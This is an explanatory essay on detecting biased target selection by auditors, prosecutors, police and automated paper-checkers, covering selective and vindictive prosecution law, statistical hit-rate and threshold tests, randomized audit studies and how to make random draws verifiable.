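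The IRS had also sharply reduced EITC audits, which complicates any before-and-after comparison. If it halved the audit rates of 3.00 percent for Black claimants and 1.04 percent for others, the gap would shrink from 1.96 to 0.98 percentage points, but Black claimants would still be nearly three times as likely to be audited.

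## Testing whether targets were chosen unfairly

Researchers could compare hundreds of thousands of tax audits, but a person who suspects unfair selection usually knows only their own case. American courts have dealt with this problem since the 1880s, and economists and statisticians have developed tests for it.

### What a defendant has to prove

San Francisco once required anyone who ran a laundry in a wooden building to get the city supervisors' permission. The ordinance didn't mention race. The supervisors refused every Chinese applicant and approved every white applicant but one, according to the Institute for Justice's *Yick Wo. v. Hopkins (1886)*. Hearing Voices' *Your Constitutional Rights!* puts the numbers at 200 Chinese applicants and 80 white ones. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out a Chinese launderer's conviction in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins, Sheriff* because the city had enforced a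 neutral rule "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". The American Institute in Taiwan's *Yick Wo v. Hopkins (1886)* describes the ruling as the first in which the Court inferred discrimination from data about how officials applied a law.

The data were unusually good because everyone who wanted to run a wooden laundry had to apply, so the city had a full list of comparable people and its decision on each. Police and prosecutors rarely have a list of the people they did not pursue.

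A century later the Court made clear that unequal results alone don't prove unfair targeting. After President Carter revived draft registration in 1980, many young men refused to sign up. According to MTSU's *Wayte v. United States (1985)*, the government at first prosecuted only men who reported themselves or whom others reported. David Wayte, who had written to officials that he wouldn't register, argued that this policy punished protesters. An appeals court accepted that the government had not prosecuted others in his position, but found no proof that it had focused on him because of his protest. The justices also ruled against him in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wayte v. United States*, holding that a defendant must show both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose, which means that officials acted at least partly "because of, not merely in spite of" the trait or activity in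 question.

An agency that acts only on reports will mostly catch people who speak out or have enemies. Under *Wayte*, this is allowed unless its officials are using the policy to go after those people. The racial gap in tax audits would also be hard to challenge, because nobody has shown that officials chose the label in order to audit Black taxpayers.

Evidence of purpose is usually in the government's files, and to see them a defendant needs a court to order discovery (the handover of evidence before trial). In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote for the Court that defendants who claim prosecutors singled them out by race must show, before they can get discovery, that the government declined to prosecute similar suspects of other races. The defendants in the case were Black and faced crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles. They had evidence that the defendants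 were Black in all 24 such cases that the local federal public defender closed in one year. The Court found this insufficient because it didn't identify people of other races whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't.

In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to a death penalty case, *United States v. Bass*. The defendant cited national figures showing that the government charged Black people with death-eligible crimes more than twice as often as white people. The justices reversed an order for discovery because the figures didn't compare people in similar circumstances.

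Courts have good reason to require more than a bare accusation before giving a defendant access to the government's evidence. Otherwise most defendants would make one, and prosecutors would spend their time explaining their choices and revealing their strategy. But under *Armstrong* a defendant has to prove about half of the claim before seeing the evidence for it. The Court suggested that the defendants could have looked for crack dealers of other races whom federal officers knew about but left to the state courts. Software could now search state court records cheaply for crack dealers of other races, but it couldn't identify which ones federal officers knew about, because that information is in the government's files.

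### Arrests in retaliation for speech

People who sue the police over a retaliatory arrest face a similar hurdle. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such a claim generally fails if the police had good reason to believe that the person had committed a crime (probable cause). This rule protects officers who make an ordinary arrest and happen to dislike the suspect, but an officer who looks hard enough can often find some violation, as Jackson warned of prosecutors.

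The Court therefore made an exception for people with objective evidence that the police don't arrest others who do the same thing but haven't engaged in the same kind of speech. Its example was jaywalking. If officers at a crossing ignore jaywalkers all day and then arrest one who has been complaining about the police, the arrest is lawful on its face, but that person can still sue.

*Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) concerned what evidence can show that someone was unfairly singled out for arrest. Sylvia Gonzalez, a council member in Castle Hills, Texas, had supported a petition to remove the city manager. The petition ended up in her binder after a meeting, she said by accident, and officials had her arrested for tampering with a government record. She searched a decade of county records and found that nobody had been charged under that law for anything similar. An appeals court required her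 to name someone who had done the same thing and not been arrested. The Supreme Court found this too strict and sent the case back. Its decision makes sense because police have no reason to record who misplaces a petition if they don't arrest people for it.

### Claims in 2025 and 2026

Defendants have had more success lately with a related claim, vindictive prosecution, which means charging someone to punish them for using a legal right. This claim can rest on the order of events in one case, while a selective prosecution claim depends on how the government treated other people.

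Kilmar Abrego Garcia's case shows how much dates can matter. Tennessee police stopped him for speeding in November 2022, and federal agents in Baltimore opened an investigation the next month. In March 2025 the government deported him to El Salvador by mistake, and he sued. The agents closed the investigation on 1 April because he had left the country. On 10 April the Supreme Court largely upheld an order for the government to help bring him back. The agents reopened the investigation a week later, and a grand jury indicted him for human smuggling on 21 May. An official in the Deputy Attorney General's office called the case "a top priority for us" in emails to the prosecutor.

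*United States of America v. Kilmar Armando Abrego Garcia* (2026), Judge Waverly Crenshaw's ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, sets out these events day by day and opens with Jackson's warning about picking the person before the crime. Crenshaw presumed that the prosecution was vindictive, gave the government a chance to prove otherwise, and dismissed the charges in May 2026 when it failed. Bloomberg Government's *Abrego Garcia Wins Dismissal of US Human-Smuggling Case* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the government "would not have brought this prosecution" if Abrego Garcia hadn't sued. He did not find actual vindictiveness. *Justice Department pushes to revive criminal case against Kilmar Abrego Garcia* (Loller, 2026) explains that such a finding usually requires something like a prosecutor's admission. The government has appealed.

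Kseniia Petrova, a Russian scientist at Harvard, failed to declare preserved frog embryos at Boston's airport in February 2025. Officials cancelled her visa and detained her, and she challenged this in court. In *United States of America v. Kseniia Petrova*, Magistrate Judge Dein (2026) notes that Homeland Security's headquarters asked for a criminal investigation only after another judge had set a hearing on her challenge, and that prosecutors filed the smuggling charge two days before the hearing.

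Petrova also claimed selective prosecution, so the two sides argued about whom to compare her with. The government proposed comparing her with travellers who had texted colleagues beforehand, hidden frog embryos or research samples in two bags, and denied having them when first asked. Probably few people have ever done all three. Dein thought this group too narrow and instead considered people who had failed to declare comparable materials. A former customs lawyer with 35 years' experience had never seen a prosecution like Petrova's. Dein ordered the government to hand over records, and in October a district judge agreed that Petrova was entitled to them.

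Prosecutors dropped the case on 3 November. The Straits Times' *US moves to drop smuggling charges against Harvard scientist* (2026) reports that they called her claims "meritless" and said that continuing would take time from more important work. They may be right about the time, since a case about frog embryos might have required officials to spend months searching files. But with the charges dropped, the public may never learn why headquarters took an interest in her.

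*The Justice Department's Abandoned Frog Embryo Smuggling Case* (Schumer, 2026) counts Petrova among at least four defendants in President Trump's second term who have produced enough initial evidence of vindictive prosecution to make the government answer it. Nobody can calculate a success rate without a count of those who tried and failed. The evidence in these cases was also unusually good, and it would be much harder to prove vindictiveness if officials kept quiet. Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, had said on television that the investigation of Abrego Garcia began after a judge questioned his deportation, and the US Attorney in Boston had posted a video about Petrova's "pedigree".

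Sometimes evidence comes out by accident. A judge in Chicago denied people charged over a protest at an immigration facility discovery on selective prosecution. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Drops Charges Against Chicago-Area Anti-ICE Protesters* reports that she offered to reconsider after learning that a prosecutor had excused grand jurors who disagreed with the government's case. The government then dropped the remaining charges, as Columbus (2026) describes in *R.I.P. Chicago Protester Prosecution (2025-2026)*.

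Judges normally leave prosecutors free to revive a case they have dropped. In July 2026 prosecutors charged David Hearn with damaging the lining of the Lincoln Memorial's Reflecting Pool, then dropped the case after finding that a contractor had botched the installation. President Trump demanded that they charge him again, partly because of Hearn's politics. Edelman (2026), in *United States v. David C. Hearn*, found that leaving prosecutors free to do so would not account for the risk that political pressure would revive a case they had already called meritless.

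### Comparing how often each group is picked

Statistical tests can reveal unfairness that no single case would show. The simplest is the benchmark test, which compares how often the selector picks members of each group. The result depends heavily on the population used for comparison.

Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of residents, 30 percent of people on the road, 40 percent of speeders and 30 percent of the drivers police stop. Its share of stops is 1.5 times its share of residents, equal to its share of people on the road, and below its share of speeders. Police therefore appear to stop the group too often, at the expected rate or too rarely, depending on the comparison. Someone testing whether a checker unfairly targets left-leaning economists would have the same trouble choosing whether to compare its targets with all economists, those who write about policy, or those whose work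 politicians cite.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) lists several attempts to find a fair population for comparison. Some researchers have used drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes to estimate who is on the road. Others have studied stops at night, when officers can't easily see a driver's race, or compared each officer with colleagues who patrol the same area at the same time. Comparing colleagues can expose one biased officer but not a bias that the whole force shares.

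Even when a benchmark test uses the right population, officers may have relied on something the data don't record. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives the example of evasive behaviour. If evasive drivers are more likely to carry drugs, and evasiveness is more common in one group, the test may indicate discrimination where there is none.

### The hit-rate test and how it fails

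The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at results instead. If a bank lends to minority applicants only when they are exceptionally safe, those borrowers should repay more often than white borrowers. Bias should have the opposite effect on the results of police searches. If officers search one group on weaker suspicion, those searches should find contraband less often, giving the group a lower hit rate.

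John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd gave this test a theoretical basis in 2001. In their model, officers want to find contraband without wasting effort, and drivers weigh the benefit of carrying it against the risk of a search. If one group's hit rate were higher, unbiased officers would search that group more. Its members would then carry contraband less often, and the hit rate would fall until it matched the other group's. Unequal hit rates would therefore be a sign of bias.

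Critics objected that the model assumes drivers know their chances of being searched and respond rationally. The model fits published research even less well, because an economist can't go back and make a 2009 paper more careful after a critic starts checking papers in 2026.

If people don't adjust in this way, the test can fail badly. Simoiu and colleagues imagine white drivers who have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers who have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers can tell high-risk drivers from low-risk ones, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10 percent. They search 100 high-risk drivers from each group and find contraband on 75 white drivers and 50 Black drivers. Someone using the hit-rate test would conclude that the officers were biased against Black drivers, although they applied the same threshold to everyone.

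The test can also miss bias. Suppose group A has 100 drivers with a 20 percent chance of carrying contraband and 100 with a 60 percent chance, while group B has 100 with a 20 percent chance and 100 with a 40 percent chance. Officers search everyone in A, but only the riskier half of B. They find contraband on 80 of 200 drivers in A and 40 of 100 in B, so both hit rates are 40 percent, even though officers searched the 100 lower-risk drivers in A and didn't search the 100 drivers in B who were just as likely to carry contraband.

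An agency can't rule out unfair selection by showing that its checks succeed equally often for every group. This success rate, or hit rate, is an average over everyone officers search, but bias shows up in how they treat the least suspicious people they search. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

### Estimating the threshold

Simoiu and colleagues responded with a test that estimates the threshold itself. They assume that an officer who stops a driver sees a probability p that the driver has contraband, and searches if p is at least t, the threshold for that driver's race in that police department. Then

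search rate = the share of stopped drivers with p ≥ t

hit rate = the average of p among drivers with p ≥ t

Researchers don't know the average risk, how widely risk varies between drivers, or the threshold for each group in each department. They observe only the search rate and the hit rate, and different combinations of the three unknowns can produce the same two rates. In one hypothetical case, officers search 71 percent of red drivers with a 39 percent hit rate, and 64 percent of blue drivers with a 44 percent hit rate. These rates fit thresholds of 30 percent for red drivers and 35 percent for blue drivers, which would be bias against red drivers. If the risks are spread differently, the same rates also fit a red threshold of 30 percent and a blue threshold of 25 percent, which would be bias against blue drivers.

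The researchers assume that the average risk and its spread each depend on one factor for race and one for the department. With four racial groups and 100 departments, this reduces the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 search and hit rates in the data. A statistical model then estimates all the unknowns together.

They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014.

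| Drivers | Share searched | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers are close, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is about half as high. The estimate for Black drivers is uncertain, but its plausible range of 3 to 10 percent is below the 14 to 16 percent range for white drivers.

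In Raleigh, the two tests gave opposite results. Officers searched Black drivers more often than white drivers and found contraband in 16 percent of searches of Black drivers, compared with 13 percent for white drivers. By the hit-rate test, this indicates bias against white drivers. But the estimated search thresholds were 6 percent for Black drivers and 9 percent for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think that Black drivers may have had contraband in plain view more often. Searches prompted by visible contraband usually succeed, so they would raise the hit rate for Black drivers even if officers searched other Black drivers on weak suspicion.

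The new test has weaknesses too. If officers search more readily at night and stop more Black drivers at night, the estimates could show bias where race played no part. The test also covers only drivers whom police have already stopped, so it can't detect bias in the stops. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that the test requires considerable statistical knowledge, which discourages people without that training from using it.

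*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) offers an easier method that combines the benchmark and hit-rate tests. Under an assumption about how the groups' risks differ, at least one of the tests must be right, so if they give the same result, both are right. Both tests indicated discrimination against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 North Carolina departments. If the assumption fails, both tests can give the same wrong result, as in the example of red and blue drivers.

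### The records a checker would have to keep

The Constitution restrains governments but not private critics, so the anonymous auditor of Saez and Zucman was free to pick them for any reason. Readers can still test whether a private checker chooses targets fairly, but only if they know about the checks that found nothing.

Suppose a website publishes serious errors in ten papers by left-leaning economists and none in papers by right-leaning ones. This could have happened in at least three ways.

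| What the website did | Left-leaning papers: checked, with errors | Right-leaning papers: checked, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Checked both sides and withheld one side's errors | 100, 10 | 100, 10 |
| Checked only one side | 100, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Checked both sides and published everything it found | 100, 10 | 100, 0 |

Readers see the same ten papers in each case. If the website checked both sides and published everything, finding no errors in 100 right-leaning papers would be strong evidence of a real difference, because the chance of that is about one in 38,000 if the true error rate is 10 percent. But every paper on the website has an error, so the hit rate appears to be 100 percent, and nobody can run these tests without the 90 or more clean results.

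The website would therefore need to record every paper it checked, including those in which it found no errors. It would also need to record every error it decided not to publish, and why. It should keep the list of papers it chose from, since a benchmark test needs a comparison population. If software ranked the papers, the website should record the scores and the threshold too. Researchers would then not have to estimate the threshold, as they do with police officers, although the scores could still be unfair.

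The record should show who asked for each check and when. Abrego Garcia's lawyers could use the dates on which agents closed and reopened his file. A log of requests could also show that someone asked for a check of an economist's work the day after the economist criticised them. Readers would also want to know if every request against one school of economists came from the same donor.

The log should include the instructions, because a checker told to look for anything that weakens the case for a wealth tax will find different faults from one told to recalculate every table. It should also include the model's version and the number of runs, since anyone who repeats a check often enough will probably get a false positive to publish.

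Even a complete log may contain too few papers to show whether targets were chosen unfairly. If a checker finds faults in 15 of 50 papers from one group and 10 of 50 from another, a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. If the counts were 150 of 500 and 100 of 500, it would arise by chance less than once in 3,000 times. A new website may need to run for years before anyone can test it, unless it also checks a random sample of papers to measure the usual rate of faults.

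Publishing the whole log could hurt people. A student who reports a professor's error might face revenge, and an author whose paper passed may not want it known that somebody suspected it. The website could publish totals and let an independent reviewer see the names. The reviewer would still have to trust that the log was complete, and it might not be. A critic can run a checker on 50 papers at home and then submit only the faulty ones for an official check. The log would then show a few requests and a very high hit rate, much as it would for someone who had good tips about which papers were faulty.

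## Random selection

A complete log lets outsiders test a selector's choices after the event. A lottery removes most of those choices in advance, so nobody's dislike of a target can affect the draw. Random selection can also deter people from breaking a rule, because they know they might be checked, and a random sample shows how often faults occur.

### When a violation stops paying

Suppose a firm gains g by breaking a rule. The chance of a check is p, and a firm that gets caught pays a total penalty F, which includes the fine, the repaid gain and any lost customers. The expected penalty is p times F, so the violation doesn't pay if

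pF ≥ g

If the firm gains $10,000 and the total penalty is $200,000, p must be at least 10,000/200,000, or 5 percent, so checking one firm in 20 would be enough.

This assumes that a check always finds the violation and that the penalty always follows. If both happen only half the time, p has to be 10 percent. If the penalty is $20,000, p has to be 50 percent, and if it is $8,000, even certain checks won't deter the firm. The formula also assumes that the firm knows the odds and acts on them calmly, which many people don't.

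An equal lottery gives everyone the same chance of being selected. Under other rules, a firm may be able to lower its chance by befriending the selector or by learning which signs a risk model uses.

### What a random sample measures

If a checker examines n random targets and finds faults in a share r of them, the true share will usually lie within this margin of r:

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

If 400 random checks find faults in 10 percent of cases, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or about 3 percentage points. The margin is about the same whether the checks are drawn from ten thousand tax returns or ten million. Halving it takes four times as many checks.

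| Random checks | Margin around a 10% fault rate | Chance of finding no case of a fault that affects one target in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 90% |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | 67% |
| 1,600 | ±1.5 points | 20% |
| 6,400 | ±0.7 points | 0.2% |

The last column shows why random selection is a poor way to catch rare, serious faults. A population of 100,000 would contain 100 such cases, and 400 random checks would most likely miss them all.

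Most checks also fall on people who did nothing wrong. In the sample of 400, about 360 targets have no fault. If the checker wrongly flags 5 percent of those, it will make 18 false accusations alongside the 40 true ones, and the measured fault rate will be 14.5 percent instead of 10. Random selection removes the selector's bias from the estimate, but not the checker's errors.

### Road projects in Indonesia

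Under the deterrence formula, more audits should mean less theft. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A village normally had a 4 percent chance of an audit by the central government's audit agency. Olken randomly chose some villages to be told, after receiving the money but before starting to build, that an audit was certain.

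To measure theft, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road and estimated how much material the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much sand and gravel is lost when nobody steals any.

In villages with the ordinary chance of an audit, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. The estimate is uncertain. One analysis of the data gave a difference of only about 5 percentage points, but most gave 8 or 9.

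Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages where an audit was certain (p = 100 percent). The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so the expected penalty remained small. Where the village head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose from a bad audit, only about 6 percent of the money was missing.

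Project officials' relatives also got more jobs on the roads when an audit was coming. The auditors didn't check who had been hired, so some of the corruption may have shifted to hiring.

An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468 per village. Olken thought a lower audit probability might be better value, since the cost rises with every audit while the deterrent effect may level off. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it compared only a very low chance of an audit with a certain one.

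### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil has used a public lottery to choose municipalities for audit since 2003. Its comptroller-general holds the draws together with the national lottery and audits how the selected municipalities spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) counts 2,241 audits in 40 draws by February 2015. A municipality's chance of selection in a single draw averaged 1.3 percent. Over a mayor's four-year term, it ranged from 8.6 percent in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4 percent in Rio de Janeiro.

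The comptroller's office also sets much of an audit's scope at random. It draws projects from the previous three or four years, such as a school building or a purchase of medicine, and sends 10 to 15 auditors to inspect them. Auditors who find clear evidence of corruption outside these projects have to report it to headquarters, which decides whether to extend the audit. An auditor who dislikes a mayor therefore can't search the whole town hall for an offence.

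Some municipalities were drawn more than once. Avis and colleagues compared them with municipalities in the same draw that were being audited for the first time. Those with an earlier audit had about 8 percent fewer acts of corruption, but no less mere mismanagement. The researchers also checked whether mayors had just learned to hide corruption better, and found no evidence that they had.

The result is slightly odd, because a municipality is exempt from the next several draws after an audit, so mayors who knew this should have felt safer for a while. Avis and colleagues suggest that mayors don't know their long-run odds, since the government has held anywhere from one to seven draws a year, and that they treat an audit as a sign that audits are common. News of other towns' audits had a similar effect. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 percent in municipalities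 with a local AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in those without local media.

An audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, about 20 percent more likely, though it remained rare. In the study's model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72 percent of the fall in corruption.

Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig that comes closer to testing the lottery itself. In May 2009 the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for an audit a year later. None of them could know in advance whether it would be drawn. The share of the 120 municipalities' purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent.

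### Workplace inspections

California's safety regulator has to choose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the regulator had picked this way with 409 similar ones that it hadn't. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, with a plausible range of 2 to 18 percent, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent.

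The draw was random, but the researchers didn't have the list it came from, so they had to look for comparison firms of the same kind in the same region. Some of those firms may have been drawn but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion over whether to go. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rated the evidence as moderate. If the regulator had kept its list, the same inspections would have produced better evidence at almost no extra cost.

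The researchers later obtained such lists from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which ranked workplaces each year by the injury rates they had reported. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction.

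The analysis the researchers had committed to in advance gave a weaker result. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years, with a 7 percent probability that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but how many is uncertain by a factor of about three. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), the researchers put the social benefit at about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times the cost. A third of that benefit would still be about 12 times the cost, so inspections may be good value either way.

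Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA would have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did if it had used a model to choose the workplaces where inspections were expected to prevent the most injuries. Using a simpler model to choose the workplaces where the most injuries were expected would have worked nearly as well. The gain would have been worth up to $850 million over a decade.

This argument for targeting itself depends on random selection. To learn which workplaces become safer after a visit, the researchers had to compare visited workplaces with similar ones that had missed a visit by chance.

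Targeting also gives employers a reason to hide injuries. OSHA's lists relied on what employers reported, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that an inspection might lead some to report fewer injuries to try to avoid another. OSHA audits a random sample of the reports and has found little misreporting. Under a lottery that ignored injury records, an employer couldn't avoid inspection by not reporting an injury.

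### What discretion was worth in Gujarat

Two experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat led to different conclusions about random selection because one used it to choose who did the checking and the other used it to choose who was checked.

Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to commission environmental audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third Party Auditors and The Response of Polluting Firms* found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants then cut their pollution. Random assignment was only one of these changes, so it can't explain the whole improvement, but it did prevent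 plants from hiring lenient auditors.

The same team then studied the state's own inspectors in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). In a sample of 960 plants, they doubled the inspection rate for some and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The team suspected poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose.

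When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one would have. The deterrence formula suggests one reason. If a regulator rarely punishes small excesses, extra visits to mildly dirty plants raise p while F stays close to zero.

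Giving up a factor of three for fairness is a large loss, especially for people who live downwind of the worst plants. But the estimate covers only pollution and doesn't measure whether inspectors spared their friends or harassed their enemies. The regulator also had poor information, so its choices could have been even better. And staff who have watched the same plants for years know more about their targets than a stranger who uses a chatbot to pursue a grudge, so the estimate is no reason to assume that the stranger's choices are three times as good as chance.

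### Harcourt's case for chance

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has argued for random selection on principle. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and courts usually ask whether the police had grounds to suspect the particular person. In *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, Harcourt and Meares (2011) propose replacing individual suspicion with random stops that resemble checkpoints. Everyone would share the burden, and police could no longer treat a person's race or neighbourhood as grounds for suspicion.

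Harcourt also opposes profiling because, by the deterrence formula, it can increase crime. Suppose two groups of 1,000 drivers each carry contraband at rates of 10 and 4 percent when police search both equally. Police then search only the first group. Its rate falls only to 9 percent, because its members have few other ways to make money. Drivers in the second group notice that police no longer search them, and their rate rises to 7 percent. Police now find contraband in 9 percent of searches instead of 7, but the number of drivers carrying it has risen from 140 to 160. Profiling would reduce crime if the first group responded more strongly than the second, so the argument depends on how strongly each group responds, which police seldom know.

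One objection to random searches is that they fall on people whom nobody has reason to suspect. A requirement of individual suspicion is meant to prevent this. A lottery spreads the burden fairly but may also increase it overall. The objection is weaker for checks of published papers, which don't involve physically searching anyone, though a false alarm can still take up a week of an author's time.

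*Randomizing Immigration Enforcement* (Benin, 2013) tests the proposal on immigration law. Benin considers this a promising place to start, but expects randomisation to run into trouble in practice. One possible problem is that officials who stop every tenth car still choose the road and decide whom to question for longer.

Harcourt, Harel and colleagues (2009), in *Randomization in Criminal Justice*, debate the wider use of chance in criminal justice, including in punishment. Chance is easier to defend for choosing whom to check than for deciding how to punish. A driver stopped at random loses ten minutes, and what happens next still has to depend on evidence. A prisoner given a longer sentence at random could fairly object that nothing justified the extra years.

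### The audits of James Comey and Andrew McCabe

Random selection can produce a result that looks rigged. The IRS's National Research Program audits randomly chosen tax returns in unusual detail to measure how well people comply with tax law. In July 2022 *The New York Times* reported that the IRS had selected both James Comey, the FBI director whom President Trump had fired, and Comey's former deputy, Andrew McCabe, for these audits. The IRS chose Comey's 2017 return in 2019 and McCabe's 2019 return in 2021, according to Accounting Today's *Comey and McCabe weren't targeted for tax audits, TIGTA finds*. The Washington Times (2022) quotes *The New York Times* on the "minuscule chances" of this happening.

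The Trusted Professional reports that the IRS drew samples of more than 10,900 returns. If that is the total for both years, and Americans filed about 150 million returns in each, a given person's chance of being selected in one year was about one in 27,500. The chance that two given people would both be selected, one in each year specified in advance, was then about one in 750 million.

That figure exaggerates the coincidence, because the selection of any two prominent Trump critics would have been just as striking. If Trump had 200 prominent critics, each with a return in both draws, the chance that the program would pick at least two was about one in 9,600. With 1,000 critics, it was about one in 400. The program also samples some kinds of return more heavily than others, so the two men's chances may have been above average. Even so, the result was unlikely enough to justify an investigation,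 particularly since the law prohibits political requests for audits.

Charles Rettig, the IRS commissioner, asked the inspector general for tax administration to investigate, and the inspector general concluded that the selection had been random. According to Law & Crime, Rettig denied any part in the selection, the review found nothing to contradict him, and the IRS had begun selecting 2017 returns about eight months before he took office. In *TIGTA Finds IRS Audit Selection Process Flawed But Not Politically Motivated* (2022), the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka suggested that the findings might end the matter.

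Federal Times' *Tax audits of Comey, McCabe were random, inspector general says* (2022) reports that the inspector general confirmed the computer programs had worked as designed, which "reduces the ability to select specific taxpayers". An insider who could secretly repeat the draw could still target someone. It would take about 19,000 attempts to have an even chance of including one chosen person, and a computer could make them in minutes. The final sample would look random, and the program would have worked as designed every time. There is no sign that anyone did this to Comey or McCabe, but the public had to trust the inspector general's word because outsiders had no way to check the draw.

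### How to make a draw checkable

Brazil partly addresses this problem by selecting municipalities in a public lottery. A selector using software can go further and let anyone repeat the draw.

Suppose a group wants to check 400 of 10,000 papers. On Monday it publishes a numbered list of all 10,000, the sample size and the formula it will use to pick the papers. It also names a public source of random numbers that haven't been generated yet, such as Saturday's national lottery or a randomness beacon, which is a service that publishes an unpredictable number at fixed times.

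On Saturday the group joins the winning numbers to each paper's number on the list and runs the combined text through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a long number. The same text always gives the same result, but the results follow no pattern that anyone could exploit. The group checks the 400 papers with the lowest results. Anyone with a laptop can repeat the calculation and should get the same 400.

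Because the list is fixed, the group can't add an enemy's papers after it has seen the winning numbers. Naming a single future draw prevents it from trying thousands of draws and keeping the one it likes. Readers can also search the list for papers that appear twice, since a duplicate would double a paper's chance of being selected.

A tax agency can't publish a list of taxpayers, but it can publish the hash of the file containing the list. Changing one character in the file would produce a different hash, so an inspector who later sees the file can confirm that nobody has altered it.

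Surprise inspections need one more step, since a factory owner could otherwise work out on Saturday night that inspectors were coming. Before the lottery, the agency can choose a secret number and publish its hash. It then combines the secret with the lottery numbers to draw the factories. After the inspections it reveals the secret, and anyone can check the hash and the draw. The agency can't steer the result because it committed to its secret before the lottery, and the owner can't predict the result without the secret. If the agency refuses to reveal the number, people should treat the draw as rigged.

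An honest draw does not show that the list was fair. A group could draw honestly from a list that contained only left-leaning economists. Brazil's draws leave out municipalities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, so the mayors of the largest cities face no risk of selection. The government also decides how many draws to hold.

If an inspector may skip targets after the draw, as in California, the agency's friends can escape scrutiny without anyone rigging the draw. The selector therefore needs to publish the reason whenever a drawn target isn't checked.

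## Selection by complaint compared with random selection

Random selection doesn't use what people already know. A nurse may know that her hospital bills the government for operations it never performed, but a fair draw gives that hospital the same chance of being checked as any other. Selection by complaint lets her direct investigators to the hospital, but it also lets a rival direct them to an honest one.

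### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain about an agency, and step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress was sensibly leaving most of the work to others, where some political scientists had thought it was neglecting its duty.

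A patrol takes legislators' time and misses anything outside its sample. The people an agency affects are already watching the part of its work that concerns them, and their complaints also show what they care about. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, graduate students' notes on the article, mentions that laws are often too vague for anyone to spot a violation until somebody complains. If a law requires "adequate" bus services, an inspector could ride every route without learning that the last bus leaves ten minutes before the hospital's evening shift ends.

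The main weakness of selection by complaint is that a well-informed outsider may lie. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models a legislature that must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing exactly what the proposal would do. An outsider who knows can advise the legislature, but may want a different result than it does. The legislature can learn from this advice only if it knows something about the outsider's motives.

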